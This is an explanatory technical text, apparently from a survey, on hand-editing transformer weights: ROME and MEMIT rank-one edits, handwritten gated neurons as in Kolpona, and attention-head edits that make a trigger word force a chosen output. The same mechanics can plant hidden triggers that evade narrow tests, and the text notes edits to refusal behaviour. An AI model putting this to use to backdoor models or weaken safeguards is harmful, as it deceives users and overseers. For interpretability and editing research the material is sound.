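Using $C$ instead of the identity reduces leakage along the common direction but increases it along the rare one. On ordinary text, the average squared leakage falls from 1.25 to 0.8. Leakage can still matter for an input that uses the rare direction. If "violin" trails "to" by 7 points after the key $(0,1)$, the leaked 6.4 points don't change the greedy output. With only those two candidates, however, they raise the probability of "violin" from about 0.1% to 35%, which a test of only the top token would miss.

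These ratios are large because the layer is tiny. In general, the average squared leakage equals $1/(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$, so it falls as the trigger's key becomes more unusual. Over ordinary text, the average of $k^\top C^{-1}k$ equals the number of neurons. In a layer with 6,400 neurons, a trigger of average rarity therefore has a typical leakage ratio of about $1/\sqrt{6400}$, or 1.25%. The ratio should be lower for a rare name or an odd phrase and higher for a common word.

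Even when the average ratio is low, a few pairs can have very high ones. Hu and colleagues computed the ratio for every pair among 128 subjects in eleven models. Most ratios were close to zero, and they clustered more tightly there in larger models, but every layer had exceptions. In the first layer of four models, the ratio between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95, so changing one man's native language there would change the other's too. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" had a ratio of 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues attribute such overlaps to related knowledge. A simpler explanation may be that the names in each pair end in the same characters, and the first layer has had little chance to combine the last token with earlier ones. In that case, editing a middle layer, as ROME does, should avoid many of these collisions.

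### Is the rescaling worth it?

Enlarging rare directions also enlarges small differences between wordings of the trigger. If a new wording moves the trigger's key from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0.8)$, the edit with $C$ produces 84% of the change, or 6.7 points, and "to" stays ahead of "violin". With the identity in place of $C$, the edit produces 90%, or 7.2 points, which is just enough to put "violin" ahead.

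Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, measured this effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after edits that changed several facts about one subject. Different wordings gave the subject similar keys, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92. Even so, a change of wording shifted the edited layer's output by an average distance of 26.1 with $C$ and 17.4 with the identity matrix in its place. The edits began to fail when random noise exceeded about 23.3, so the average shift was over this limit with $C$ and under it with the identity. The paper recommends dropping $C$, on the grounds that different subjects already have nearly perpendicular keys, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04.

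This argument is weaker for a single trigger with a single output, because isolated edits in the same model tolerated noise of 92.9. The claim about perpendicular keys may also not hold everywhere. Hu and colleagues found that last-layer activations in two Llama 3 models tended to be perpendicular only after rescaling by $C$. The disagreement may arise because people edit much earlier layers.

### Many facts and several layers

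ROME's formula has room for one new key. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. It drops the requirement that the new output be exact and minimises the squared error over old and new associations together. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$, and the gaps between wanted and current outputs as the columns of $R$, the solution is

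$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top].$$

$\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets how strongly the edit preserves the old associations. The term $K_1K_1^\top$ accounts for overlap among the new triggers, so that two similar subjects do not each receive the other's change on top of their own.

With just one new fact, the formula reduces to

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C_0^{-1}k_*)^\top}{1 + k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*},$$

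which is ROME's edit with an extra 1 in the denominator. In the two-neuron example with $\lambda = 1$, the trigger now receives $1.25/2.25$, or 56% of the change, and the key $(0,1)$ receives 44%. The second is still 0.8 times the first. For a single fact, then, MEMIT's softer condition weakens the edit and its leakage by the same factor and makes the gate no more selective.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places the two methods on one scale by weighting new and old associations separately. As the weight on the new associations grows without limit, the edit fits them exactly, as in ROME. As the weight on the old associations grows without limit, the edit can use only directions orthogonal to the old keys, which is the idea behind null-space methods.

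MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, because smaller weight changes tend to be more robust. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. Gradient descent first finds the residual-stream vector that would produce the new object if it appeared after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the change needed to reach that vector, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If each layer delivers its full share, an 8-point push needs about 1.3 points from each. Editing one layer changes the keys in the next, so MEMIT recomputes the activations after every layer. Editing 10,000 facts in GPT-J took about seven and a half hours, or 2.7 seconds per fact.

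### Results on early and current models

Meng and colleagues built a dataset of false facts called CounterFact to test ROME. They made 7,500 of these edits to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and 2,000 to GPT-J, one at a time on a fresh copy of the model, and compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer:

| Model | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
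| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

The first two columns give the share of prompts on which the new object was more probable than the true one. The third gives the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the true object remained more probable. Fine-tuning forced the output as well as ROME did, but it also spread that output to similar subjects, which ROME mostly avoided.

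This standard is much lower than requiring an exact output, since "Paris" at 2% counts as a success if "Seattle" has 1%. The margin between the two probabilities is more informative. In GPT-2 XL, the new object's probability exceeded the true one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt but only 62.7 on paraphrases. On zsRE, a question-answering dataset where the new answer had to be the model's top prediction, ROME scored 99.8% on the edited question and 88.1% on a paraphrase.

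The edits affected free text as well as the tested prompts. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and credited him with the first vaccine. Its description of the physicist Robert Millikan did not change, and it still wrongly called him an astronomer, as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers compared such texts for 50 edits with texts from a constrained form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

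MEMIT kept most of this performance after 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, scoring 98.9% on the edited prompts, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on similar subjects. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row left all three scores at about 50%, which is what choosing randomly between the two objects would give.

ROME's success rate remains high on current models. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, applied ROME to Qwen3.5-9B and found that it succeeded on 100% of the edited prompts and 98.6% of paraphrases. When asked about a different property of the same subject, the edited model preferred the new object to the correct answer in 67% of cases, compared with 6% before the edit. With MEMIT, the figure was 75%. For questions about the same property of a different subject, the rate rose only from 14% to 18% with ROME.

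The formula explains this pattern. A language model processes text from left to right, so the key at "Needle" is the same in "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle was designed by". The edit therefore adds the same amount of the "Paris" vector in both, usually close to the full change, and only the later layers can keep "Paris" out of the second answer. That may be acceptable when every "ladder" should trigger "violin". If the trigger is a combination, such as a subject with a particular question, the edit would have to use a key from a token after both parts have appeared. Meng and colleagues tried keys at tokens after the subject, and those edits generalised less well, leaked more, or both.

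Large batches of edits also work on newer models, at least for the edited prompts. Liu, Liu and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B with a MEMIT-style method, and the new object was the model's first choice on 91.3% of the edited prompts but only 49.0% of paraphrases. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after all 10,000. Locality was already poor after 1,000 edits, at 11.3%, and fell to 8.8% after 10,000. The test may account for some of this, since even an unedited Llama 3 model did badly on the standard locality questions.

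### What the algebra does not guarantee

The equation $W'k_* = v_*$ is exact, but $k_*$ is an average over 50 random prefixes, and a real sentence almost never produces exactly that key. Each occurrence of the trigger has its own key and so receives its own fraction of the change. The edit works in practice because those fractions are usually close to 1 and gradient descent tends to give "Paris" a large lead, so "Paris" can remain the top output even when the change is not applied in full.

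The algebra also doesn't account for the layers after the edited one. They affect the edit only through the search for $v_*$, which checks a single prompt with different prefixes, plus the "is a" prompt. Many vectors can pass those checks and still produce different outputs on other text. Ye, Yang and colleagues found that the step size alone can determine which one the search finds. Most methods use the large step size of 0.5 from ROME and MEMIT. In Llama 3.1 8B, this produced vectors far longer than the model's normal ones, even after a correction that caps their length. Reducing the step size to 0.01 brought their length back to normal. With that change alone, MEMIT did better on every measure than another version with three sets of extra constraints meant to prevent overfitting.

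In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) edited layer 17 of GPT-2 XL so that "Elon Musk was born in" would continue with "Germany" instead of "South Africa". They then multiplied the residual stream at each layer by the unembedding matrix to rank the possible next tokens. In the unedited model, nothing related to South Africa reached the top ten before layer 39. In the edited model, "Germany" was already first at layer 24. This is only one case, but it suggests that the edit produces the answer by a different route from the one the model uses for facts learned in training. Later layers that normally help select the right fact for the question may then have less influence.

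Some rewordings never activate the edit. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. In the second sentence the tower's name comes last, so the model has to predict it before the key that would trigger the edit has appeared.

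## How can a single feed-forward neuron be written by hand?

A rank-one edit has no threshold, so an edit meant for "ladder" also partly affects "stepladder". A neuron applies a non-linear function to its input, so it can output almost nothing until the trigger appears. One can therefore rewrite a single neuron to detect "ladder" and push the model towards "violin".

### The gated neuron

In the key-value reading, each neuron has one input vector. The neurons of most current models, including Llama and Qwen, have two. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the arithmetic. If $x$ is the residual stream after rescaling, the neuron adds

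$$\Delta(x) = \text{silu}(g\cdot x)\,(p\cdot x)\,u, \qquad \text{silu}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The gate vector $g$ mainly determines when the neuron is active. The gate's output is then multiplied by $p\cdot x$, where $p$ is the up vector. This product can be negative, so the same neuron can add its output vector $u$ in one context and subtract it in another. We first assume that $p\cdot x$ is always 1, so that the activation depends only on the gate.

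Let the gate reading $g\cdot x$ be +6 after "ladder" and −6 elsewhere, and let $u$ raise the "violin" logit by 2 for each unit of activation:

| Gate reading | Activation | Points added to "violin" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 12.00 | 24.0 |
| 6 (after "ladder") | 5.99 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.28 | −0.28 | −0.56 |
| −6 (elsewhere) | −0.015 | −0.03 |

After "ladder", the logit for "violin" is 7 points below the logit for "to", so the neuron's push of 12 points puts "violin" 5 ahead. If those were the only two candidates, "violin" would have a probability of 99.3%. Everywhere else the neuron lowers the "violin" logit by 0.03, which is too little to matter. The push reaches 7 points only when the gate reading is at least 3.6, so a weaker match leaves the greedy output unchanged.

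The first row shows that a strong match can push much harder than necessary, because SiLU keeps growing roughly in proportion to its input. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) calls this property an open positive tail. A second neuron can cap the push. If its gate reading is always 6 lower than the first neuron's and its output vector is $-u$, it cancels nearly all of the first neuron's growth beyond 6, and the pair adds about 12 points however strong the match.

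These figures also assume that the edit doesn't change the final normalisation. That step divides the whole vector by a measure of its length, which the edit affects. If the edit makes the vector 10% longer, "violin" ends at 12.7 instead of 14 and "to" at 8.2 instead of 9, so the lead shrinks from 5 to 4.5. The −0.03 elsewhere is rescaled in the same way.

### Choosing the three vectors

In *Kolpona*, Farazi, Uddin and colleagues (2026) give formulas for all three vectors. They wrote neurons into Qwen models to correct the models' bad habits in Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits.

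Like a steering vector, the gate starts from the difference $d$ between the layer's average input just after the trigger and its average input on ordinary text. If $x$ is the layer's current input, a large $d\cdot x$ indicates the trigger.

The up vector can supply a constant, as in the example, or measure something else. In one Kolpona neuron, the gate opens where the model is about to write the line that sets when a circuit responds to its clock. The up vector measures whether the specification called for a reset that takes effect only on a clock edge, and the sign of that measurement determines which of two tokens gets the push. In the study by Skianis and Likas, the editors often used the same key for both input vectors, so a 10% match produces only about 1% of the full push.

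The output vector should raise the target and leave other important tokens alone. Let the rows of $J$ give the effect of a small change in the residual stream on each logit, with the final normalisation included. Farazi and colleagues choose the shortest $u$ that meets two conditions:

$$\min_u \lVert u\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_T u = \delta,\quad J_P u = 0.$$

$T$ is the set of target tokens, $\delta$ is the desired push on them per unit of activation, and $P$ is the set of tokens to protect, such as the most probable ones at that point. If $A$ is $J_T$ stacked on $J_P$, the solution is $u = A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}(\delta, 0)$.

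Suppose the residual stream has two entries, the row for "violin" is $(1,1)$ and the row for "viola" is $(1,0)$. The shortest vector that raises "violin" by 2 is $(1,1)$, but it also raises "viola" by 1. The vector $(0,2)$ raises "violin" by 2 and leaves "viola" unchanged, but it is 41% longer, so it disturbs the normalisation more. The formula is accurate only for small pushes, because its error grows with the square of the push.

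### A threshold without a bias

The gate reading has to be well below zero on ordinary text, and $d\cdot x$ usually isn't. If the neuron had a bias, one could simply lower it. Qwen's feed-forward neurons have none, so the threshold has to come from the input itself. This requires a direction $b$ for which $b\cdot x$ is close to 1 whatever the text:

$$g = \gamma\,(d - \tau b), \qquad g\cdot x \approx \gamma\,(d\cdot x - \tau).$$

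If $d\cdot x$ is 10 after "ladder" and at most 4 elsewhere, a threshold $\tau$ of 7 and a gain $\gamma$ of 2 give a reading of +6 after "ladder" and at most −6 elsewhere.

Such directions exist because trained models contain a few very large activations that barely change with the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) summarises earlier evidence that models use them as implicit biases. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, sets $b = \bar{x}/(\bar{x}\cdot\bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ is the layer's average input. $b\cdot x$ does not have to be perfectly constant. If it varied by 2.5%, as the activation that Syed used did, the gate reading in the example would change by only about 0.35.

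Farazi and colleagues also prove a limit on the leakage. If the gate reading is $-t$ or lower, with $t \ge 1$, then

$$\lVert\Delta(x)\rVert \le t\,e^{-t}\,|p\cdot x|\,\lVert u\rVert.$$

The factor $te^{-t}$ is 0.015 at $t = 6$ and 0.00007 at $t = 12$. Therefore, doubling the gain and halving $u$ keeps the 12-point push after "ladder" and cuts the change elsewhere from 0.03 points to less than 0.0001. A shallow threshold can make a neuron unusable. The team discarded one early Kolpona neuron because it affected every position through the final normalisation.

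Oskin measured how much the threshold helps in a 12-layer GPT-2-style model with ungated neurons and no biases. Each edit tied a target token to a trigger token. An edit passed if it brought the target into the top ten predictions after the trigger, did not promote it elsewhere and raised the loss on held-out text by less than 10%. Across 23 token pairs and a range of depths and strengths, 25% of edits passed without a threshold and 75% with one. Part of the improvement comes from the activation function's slightly negative outputs for negative inputs, which make the target less likely where the trigger is absent. The test allows this small side effect because it only checks that the target is not promoted there.

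Moving the target into the top ten is much weaker than forcing an output, but some of these edits raised the target further. In one set of trials without a threshold, a single neuron moved the target from rank 578 to rank 1 after the trigger. The target's rank elsewhere hardly changed, from 778 to 782, and the loss rose from 3.173 to 3.181.

Oskin compared the single neuron with ROME's formula in the same layer. The neuron brought the target into the top ten and raised the loss by 0.0016. ROME's formula raised the loss by 0.068 to achieve the same result when the value was the target's unembedding direction. With ROME's usual optimised value, the target reached first place, but the loss rose by 0.611. This comparison covers one small model and single-token triggers. It also applies ROME to the eleventh of twelve layers, while its inventors edited middle layers, so the gap may be smaller where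 ROME works best.

### How wide should the gate be?

The states that follow "ladder" vary between sentences. In the example, an occurrence with $d\cdot x = 8.5$ gets only 5.7 points and fails. Lowering $\tau$ to 5 would make it succeed, but ordinary text with $d\cdot x = 4$ would then have a gate reading of −2 instead of −6. Choosing the threshold on the same sentences that produced $d$ would make the separation look better than it is. Farazi and colleagues therefore kept a gate only if it also separated new examples, and counted how often it opened at several hundred thousand ordinary positions.

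An earlier method learned this compromise by training. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, froze a model and added one neuron to its last feed-forward layer for each mistake. They worked in the last layer because no later layer could cancel the correction. Gradient descent set the neuron's input vector, output vector and bias, using three kinds of penalty:

- an edit loss, which falls as the corrected answer becomes more probable
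- an activation loss, which falls as the neuron responds more strongly to the mistake
- a memory loss, which rises if the neuron responds to any of 40,000 stored inputs from other examples

For neurons with the GELU function, which resembles SiLU, the memory loss aims for readings below −3 on the stored inputs and at least 3 below the reading on the mistake. Huang and colleagues tested the method on a fact-checking classifier and a question-answering model with 139 million weights. They made about 139 corrections per run to the second model, and repeated the experiment without the memory loss:

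| Question answering | Corrected question | Paraphrases | Corrections kept to the end | Share of original accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With memory loss | 99.9% | 82% | 99% | 99.6% |
| Without memory loss | 99% | 94% | 21% | 15.4% |

Without the memory loss, the neurons responded to more paraphrases, but also to each other's questions and to unrelated ones. The figure in the last column is high, but the original model answered only 23.1% of the test questions correctly, so it had fewer correct answers to lose than a strong model would.

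In a longer run, the method made 2,308 corrections. At the end, 97% of them still held, and the model kept 94.8% of its original accuracy. The model had made 2,766 mistakes on the same questions before any editing, so some neurons must have corrected mistakes they had not been trained on.

### Forcing more than one token

A feed-forward neuron acts at one position at a time, so producing a fixed string generally requires boosting the next token at every decoding step. To make "ladder" produce "violin teapot seventeen", one neuron would have to respond to "ladder", another to "ladder violin" and a third to "ladder violin teapot". The second neuron must stay inactive when "violin" appears in other contexts, so it needs attention to have carried information about "ladder" to the new position.

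A familiar string needs fewer neurons, because the model can already complete parts of it. After "Massachusetts Institute", for example, a model will probably supply "of Technology" without any added neurons. Huang and colleagues therefore give the model the correct earlier tokens and add neurons only for the tokens it still gets wrong. Counting errors this way can miss failures in free generation, where one neuron's failure leaves the next with a beginning it was not built for.

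### Overwriting or appending

One option is to write the new vectors over a neuron that the model seldom uses, which leaves the model's size and speed unchanged. Farazi and colleagues did this in Qwen3.5-4B, where each neuron has 7,680 weights. They chose neurons with low average activation on Verilog practice tasks.

A low average can hide a rare but important use. A neuron that is barely active on Verilog might matter for French, and tests on Verilog would not reveal the harm from replacing it. Comparing the model before and after the edit also measures the combined effect of removing the old neuron and adding the new one.

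The other option is to append neurons whose weights are all zero. They contribute nothing until someone writes to them, so adding them leaves the original model unchanged. In Qwen3.8-27B, Farazi and colleagues widened every feed-forward layer from 17,408 to 17,536 neurons and stored the 128 new ones separately. However, the matrices no longer have their standard shapes, so software that expects the original sizes needs adjusting.

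Appending neurons also makes the model larger. The 2,308 corrections added 4.5% to the size of the question-answering model, and Huang and colleagues suggest periodically fine-tuning the original model on the accumulated mistakes so that the extra neurons can be removed. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth by adding a single neuron and having a separate network generate its weights for each query, but the edited model then depends on other networks running beside it.

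### Kolpona's neurons in practice

Kolpona consists of the handwritten neurons and a system of agents that propose, test and select circuit designs. Claude proposed every neuron under the researchers' supervision, using a program that blocked gradients and optimisers. It looked for frequent failures on practice tasks and skipped any whose starting point a linear test could not detect.

The researchers tested each neuron by running the original and edited models on new practice tasks with the same random seeds. They kept the neuron if the targeted failure disappeared, no new type of failure appeared and the edited model gained more tasks than it lost. They then tested the accumulated edits together, using an exact test to check whether the gains outnumbered the losses by more than chance would explain.

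The final set for the 4B model occupied 25 neurons, 16 for the model working alone and nine for its work as an agent. Some of the effects on practice tasks were:

| Trigger | Push | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix of a binary number | Blocks the digits 2 to 9 | Tasks solved rose from 13.3% to 17.2% |
| "output" in a list of ports | "reg" +4, "logic" −4 | Duplicate declarations fell from 27 to 3 |
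| An assignment | "case" −16 | Probability of "case" fell from 0.66 to 0.00 |
| Choice of reset type | Towards the type in the specification | Wrong resets fell from 52 to 21 of 128 |
| Start of an agent's first answer | Marker that opens a tool call +12 | Fired on 120 of 120 first turns and no plain prompts |

The neurons rarely fired in the wrong place, but some missed many triggers. A pair for one syntax error fired on only 47 of 96 intended positions and on no ordinary ones. Another pair, which restarted the model's reasoning after a compiler error, fired on 113 of 125 such turns and on none of 125 others.

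On VerilogEval v2, a benchmark of 156 circuit-design tasks, the 16 neurons raised the 4B model's score from 31.7% to 55.4%. The model did better on 63 tasks and worse on 9. More than half of the gain came from the first round of edits, which mainly stopped the model from using all its tokens on reasoning. The number of answers that hit the token limit fell from 152 to 25 out of 312. One neuron from that round lowers the logit of "Wait" at every position, so it is an ungated injection stored in a neuron. The total gain is therefore poor evidence that precise triggers help, and the individual effects in the table are more informative.

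The benchmark also influenced the edits, because the second round targeted a reset failure found in the first benchmark results. The evidence for the last two rounds is cleaner, as they added 1.3 percentage points on 10,824 paired practice problems (p = 0.008). The edits also helped on Python problems, which were not used to build them. The score on MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, rose from 67.7% to 77.5%. On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, the change from 42.0% to 43.5% was within noise.

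Farazi and colleagues explain why fixing a rare habit cannot gain much. If the edit changes the output on a share $P(D)$ of tasks, rescues a fraction $r$ of those and breaks a fraction $s$, the change in accuracy is

$$P(D)\,(r-s).$$

If an edit changes 10% of answers, and corrects 30% of those but breaks another 10% of them, accuracy rises by only two points. Under sampling, an edit will almost always break some answers, because changing one token also changes the text that follows. The neurons helped least on designs that move through a sequence of states, where most failures are logic errors that can't be fixed by correcting a single token.

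The 27B model had far fewer unwanted behaviours and received one edit, a pair of neurons that add 12 points to the score of the tool-call marker at the start of an agent's first answer. On 200 new practice tasks, the number of first answers that opened with a compiler call rose from 181 to 198, but the number of solved tasks stayed at 171, with seven gained and seven lost. Kolpona's best-known result, 94.9% on VerilogEval v2 with this model, therefore comes almost entirely from the base model and the agents.

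## Can attention weights be edited to the same end?

Attention weights can in principle be edited to the same end, but most editing methods leave them unchanged and rely on the model's existing attention heads. A trigger that spans several words or appears earlier in the text needs attention, because a feed-forward neuron takes input from only one position.

### The two halves of a head

A head has four matrices. If $x_i$ is the rescaled residual stream at the current position and $x_j$ is the same at position $j$, which can be the current position or an earlier one, the head computes a score, a share and an output:

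$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = W_O\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,W_V x_j.$$

Here $d$ is the width of the head, often 64 or 128. The query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$ determine which positions the head reads, while the value matrix $W_V$ and output matrix $W_O$ determine what it carries over from them. Elhage and colleagues point out that these functions are separable, so an editor can change either one without changing the other.

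They also show how to read the second half from the weights. Multiplying $W_O W_V$ by the token vectors on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other gives a table of how each attended word changes each logit. In a head that copies text, each word mainly raises its own logit. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found copying heads in small character-level models by multiplying weight matrices this way. Someone editing the weights could use the same table to find a head worth reusing, although it leaves out what the other layers do.

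### Changing what a head carries

Let $r_i = \sum_j a_{ij} W_V x_j$ be the mix of values that the head has collected. A rank-one edit to the output matrix gives

$$(W_O + uv^\top)\,r_i = W_O r_i + \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,(v\cdot W_V x_j)\Big)u.$$

As in a feed-forward layer, the edit injects $u$ with a strength that depends on the input, but here that strength is multiplied by the share of attention the head gives each word. Suppose $v\cdot W_V x_j$ is 15 for "ladder" and 0 for other words, and each unit of strength adds one point to "violin". If the head gives "ladder" 60% of its attention, "violin" gains 9 points, more than the 7 it needs. In a sentence where "ladder" gets 40%, "violin" gains only 6 points and the edit fails.

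One can instead edit the value matrix, replacing $W_V$ with $W_V + pq^\top$. This edit detects the trigger from the whole residual stream, so it can separate "ladder" from "stepladder" more finely than an edit whose input is only the head's 64 or 128 numbers. However, it can write only vectors of the form $W_O p$, and the "violin" direction may lie largely outside that set.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, apply rank-one edits to the output matrices of single heads and to single feed-forward neurons. They start from a steering vector $\hat v$ of length 1 and change each component's matrix $W$ by

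$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\hat v\,\hat k^\top, \qquad \hat k = \frac{W^\top \hat v}{\lVert W^\top \hat v\rVert}.$$

The strength $\lambda$ depends on the cosine similarity $g$ between $\hat v$ and the component's average output. It is zero when $|g|$ is below a cutoff. Otherwise, its size is the excess over the cutoff divided by a constant, and it has the same sign as $g$. With a cutoff of 0.1 and a divisor of 0.2, a head with $g = 0.3$ gets $\lambda = 1$, one with $g = -0.3$ gets $\lambda = -1$, and one with $g = 0.05$ is unchanged.

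Steer2Edit's edits for truthfulness and for refusing harmful requests fell on a few attention heads, while its edits for shorter reasoning were spread over many neurons in many layers. At equal performance on other tasks, it beat the best steering method by 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on reasoning length. This is good evidence that attention weights can control a broad tendency, but little evidence about forced outputs. Substituting $\hat k$ into the formula gives a multiple of $\hat v\hat v^\top W$, so the edit only scales what a head already writes along $\hat v$ and cannot force a new output.

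For individual facts, the closest comparison of attention and feed-forward edits comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*. Their method, IntAttn-Edit, applies MEMIT's formula to attention output matrices as well, treating the heads' combined values as the key. It divides the edit between the two kinds of layer, with 30% going to attention in Qwen2.5-7B and 10% in Mistral-7B. After a batch of 500 edits, the results were:

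| Model and dataset | Edit success, MEMIT | Edit success, IntAttn-Edit | Locality, MEMIT | Locality, IntAttn-Edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 91.1% | 92.1% | 32.5% | 34.4% |
| Mistral-7B, ZsRE | 83.6% | 86.2% | 32.8% | 34.4% |
| Mistral-7B, WikiData counterfact | 72.2% | 77.8% | 32.8% | 35.9% |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. Moving more of the edit to attention slightly improved locality but lowered edit success. These results therefore support attention edits as a supplement but give no reason to prefer them.

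An earlier method, *PMET* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), deliberately left the attention weights unchanged. It searched for changes to the attention and feed-forward outputs together, then wrote only the feed-forward change into the weights. Li, Li and colleagues had run 1,209 factual statements through GPT-J and found that feed-forward layers changed the residual stream less and less after layer 15, while attention kept changing it throughout. They concluded that attention holds general patterns for extracting knowledge, which a new fact does not alter.

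IntAttn-Edit takes the opposite view. Restoring attention outputs in roughly the first five layers of Qwen2.5-7B did much to recover a garbled fact, and the paper infers that those layers store facts. Neither argument is strong, because constant change doesn't rule out storage, and early attention may matter only because it combines the words of a name, such as "Space" and "Needle".

Feed-forward edits work partly through attention. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, traced edits made by several methods and found that attention in the middle and late layers contributed most to promoting the new answer. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes one reason. The search for a new value can increase attention to the edited subject, as well as change what attention collects from it. When the researchers blocked this effect, edits still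 succeeded on easy facts, but the success rate fell sharply on hard ones. Attention can also work against an edit. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that some late attention modules raised the probability of the original answer again.

### Changing which position a head reads

Editing the query and key matrices can make a head attend to "ladder" wherever it stands. The editor takes over one of the head's $d$ coordinates and writes a new row $q$ into the query matrix and a new row $k$ into the key matrix. Apart from the loss of whatever that coordinate did before, each score changes by

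$$\frac{(q\cdot x_i)(k\cdot x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

If $k$ detects "ladder" and $q$ reads a nearly constant direction, like the one that supplied the handwritten neurons' threshold, every position will attend to "ladder". In a head of width 128, the product has to be about 90 to add 8 to the score.

How much attention those 8 points buy depends on the length of the text. If $n$ other tokens all have a score of 0, the trigger's share is $e^8/(e^8+n)$. Suppose the head would add 10 points to "violin" if it gave "ladder" all of its attention:

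| Other tokens | Share at score 8 | Points for "violin" | Share at score 12 | Points for "violin" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 97% | 9.7 | 99.9% | 10.0 |
| 999 | 75% | 7.5 | 99.4% | 9.9 |
| 9,999 | 23% | 2.3 | 94% | 9.4 |

"Violin" needs 7 points, so with a score of 8 the edit stops working once the text has about 1,280 other tokens. Tests on single sentences alone would show a perfect hit rate. Each tenfold increase in length takes another 2.3 points of score to offset. Because the head averages over the tokens, a second "ladder" in a text of 100 tokens raises the combined share of attention only from 97% to 98%.

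The attention shares must also sum to one when the trigger is absent. In a text of 100 tokens with equal scores, the head then gives each token a share of 1%. This does no harm if the value side of the edit also responds to "ladder" and carries nothing from other words. But if the head carries the "violin" vector from every token it reads, "violin" gains 10 points everywhere.

A safer design makes the head attend by default to one token, usually the first in the text, and copy nothing from it. If the first token scores 8 and the trigger 16, the head puts 97% of its attention on the first token in a 100-token text without the word "ladder", and almost all of it on "ladder" when the word appears. Many trained heads already put most of their attention on the first token when nothing else matches, so an editor may only have to preserve this.

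### Triggers of more than one word

To produce "violin" after "red ladder" but not after "blue ladder" or "red chair", the model has to combine information about both words. Initially, the vector at "ladder" is the same whatever came before. A previous-token head, which always attends one position back, can copy information about "red" into that vector. The copy can occupy directions of the residual stream that "ladder" doesn't use, so both words remain readable from the vector.

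After that, one handwritten neuron is enough. Let $p$ be 1 if the previous word was "red" and $c$ be 1 if the current word is "ladder", with both 0 otherwise, and set the gate reading to $12(p+c) - 18$. With the same neuron as before, which adds 2 points per unit of activation, this gives:

| Text ends in | Gate reading | Points added to "violin" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "red ladder" | +6 | 12.0 |
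| "blue ladder" or "red chair" | −6 | −0.03 |
| "blue chair" | −18 | 0 |

Induction heads are the best-known example of attention heads working together in this way. If a text contains "ladder violin" and later "ladder" again, an induction head predicts "violin". A previous-token head first records at "violin" that the word before it was "ladder". At the second "ladder", a head in a later layer attends to the position with that record and copies "violin". The second step needs the result of the first, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Olsson and colleagues studied them in larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

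Induction heads can also distort a test of an edit. If the prompt already contains "ladder violin", even an unedited model may output "violin" after the next "ladder".

A single head can detect two words if its query row responds to "ladder" and its key row to "red", because the product is large only when both are present. Elhage and colleagues call such patterns skip-trigrams. This trigger would also match "red wooden ladder", which the experimenter may not want. When "red" appears without "ladder", the extra score is zero, but "red" still gets an ordinary share of attention. In a five-word sentence that share is 20%, which adds 2 points to "violin". Without a resting place for its attention, the head boosts "violin" in short texts that lack the trigger and misses the trigger in long texts.

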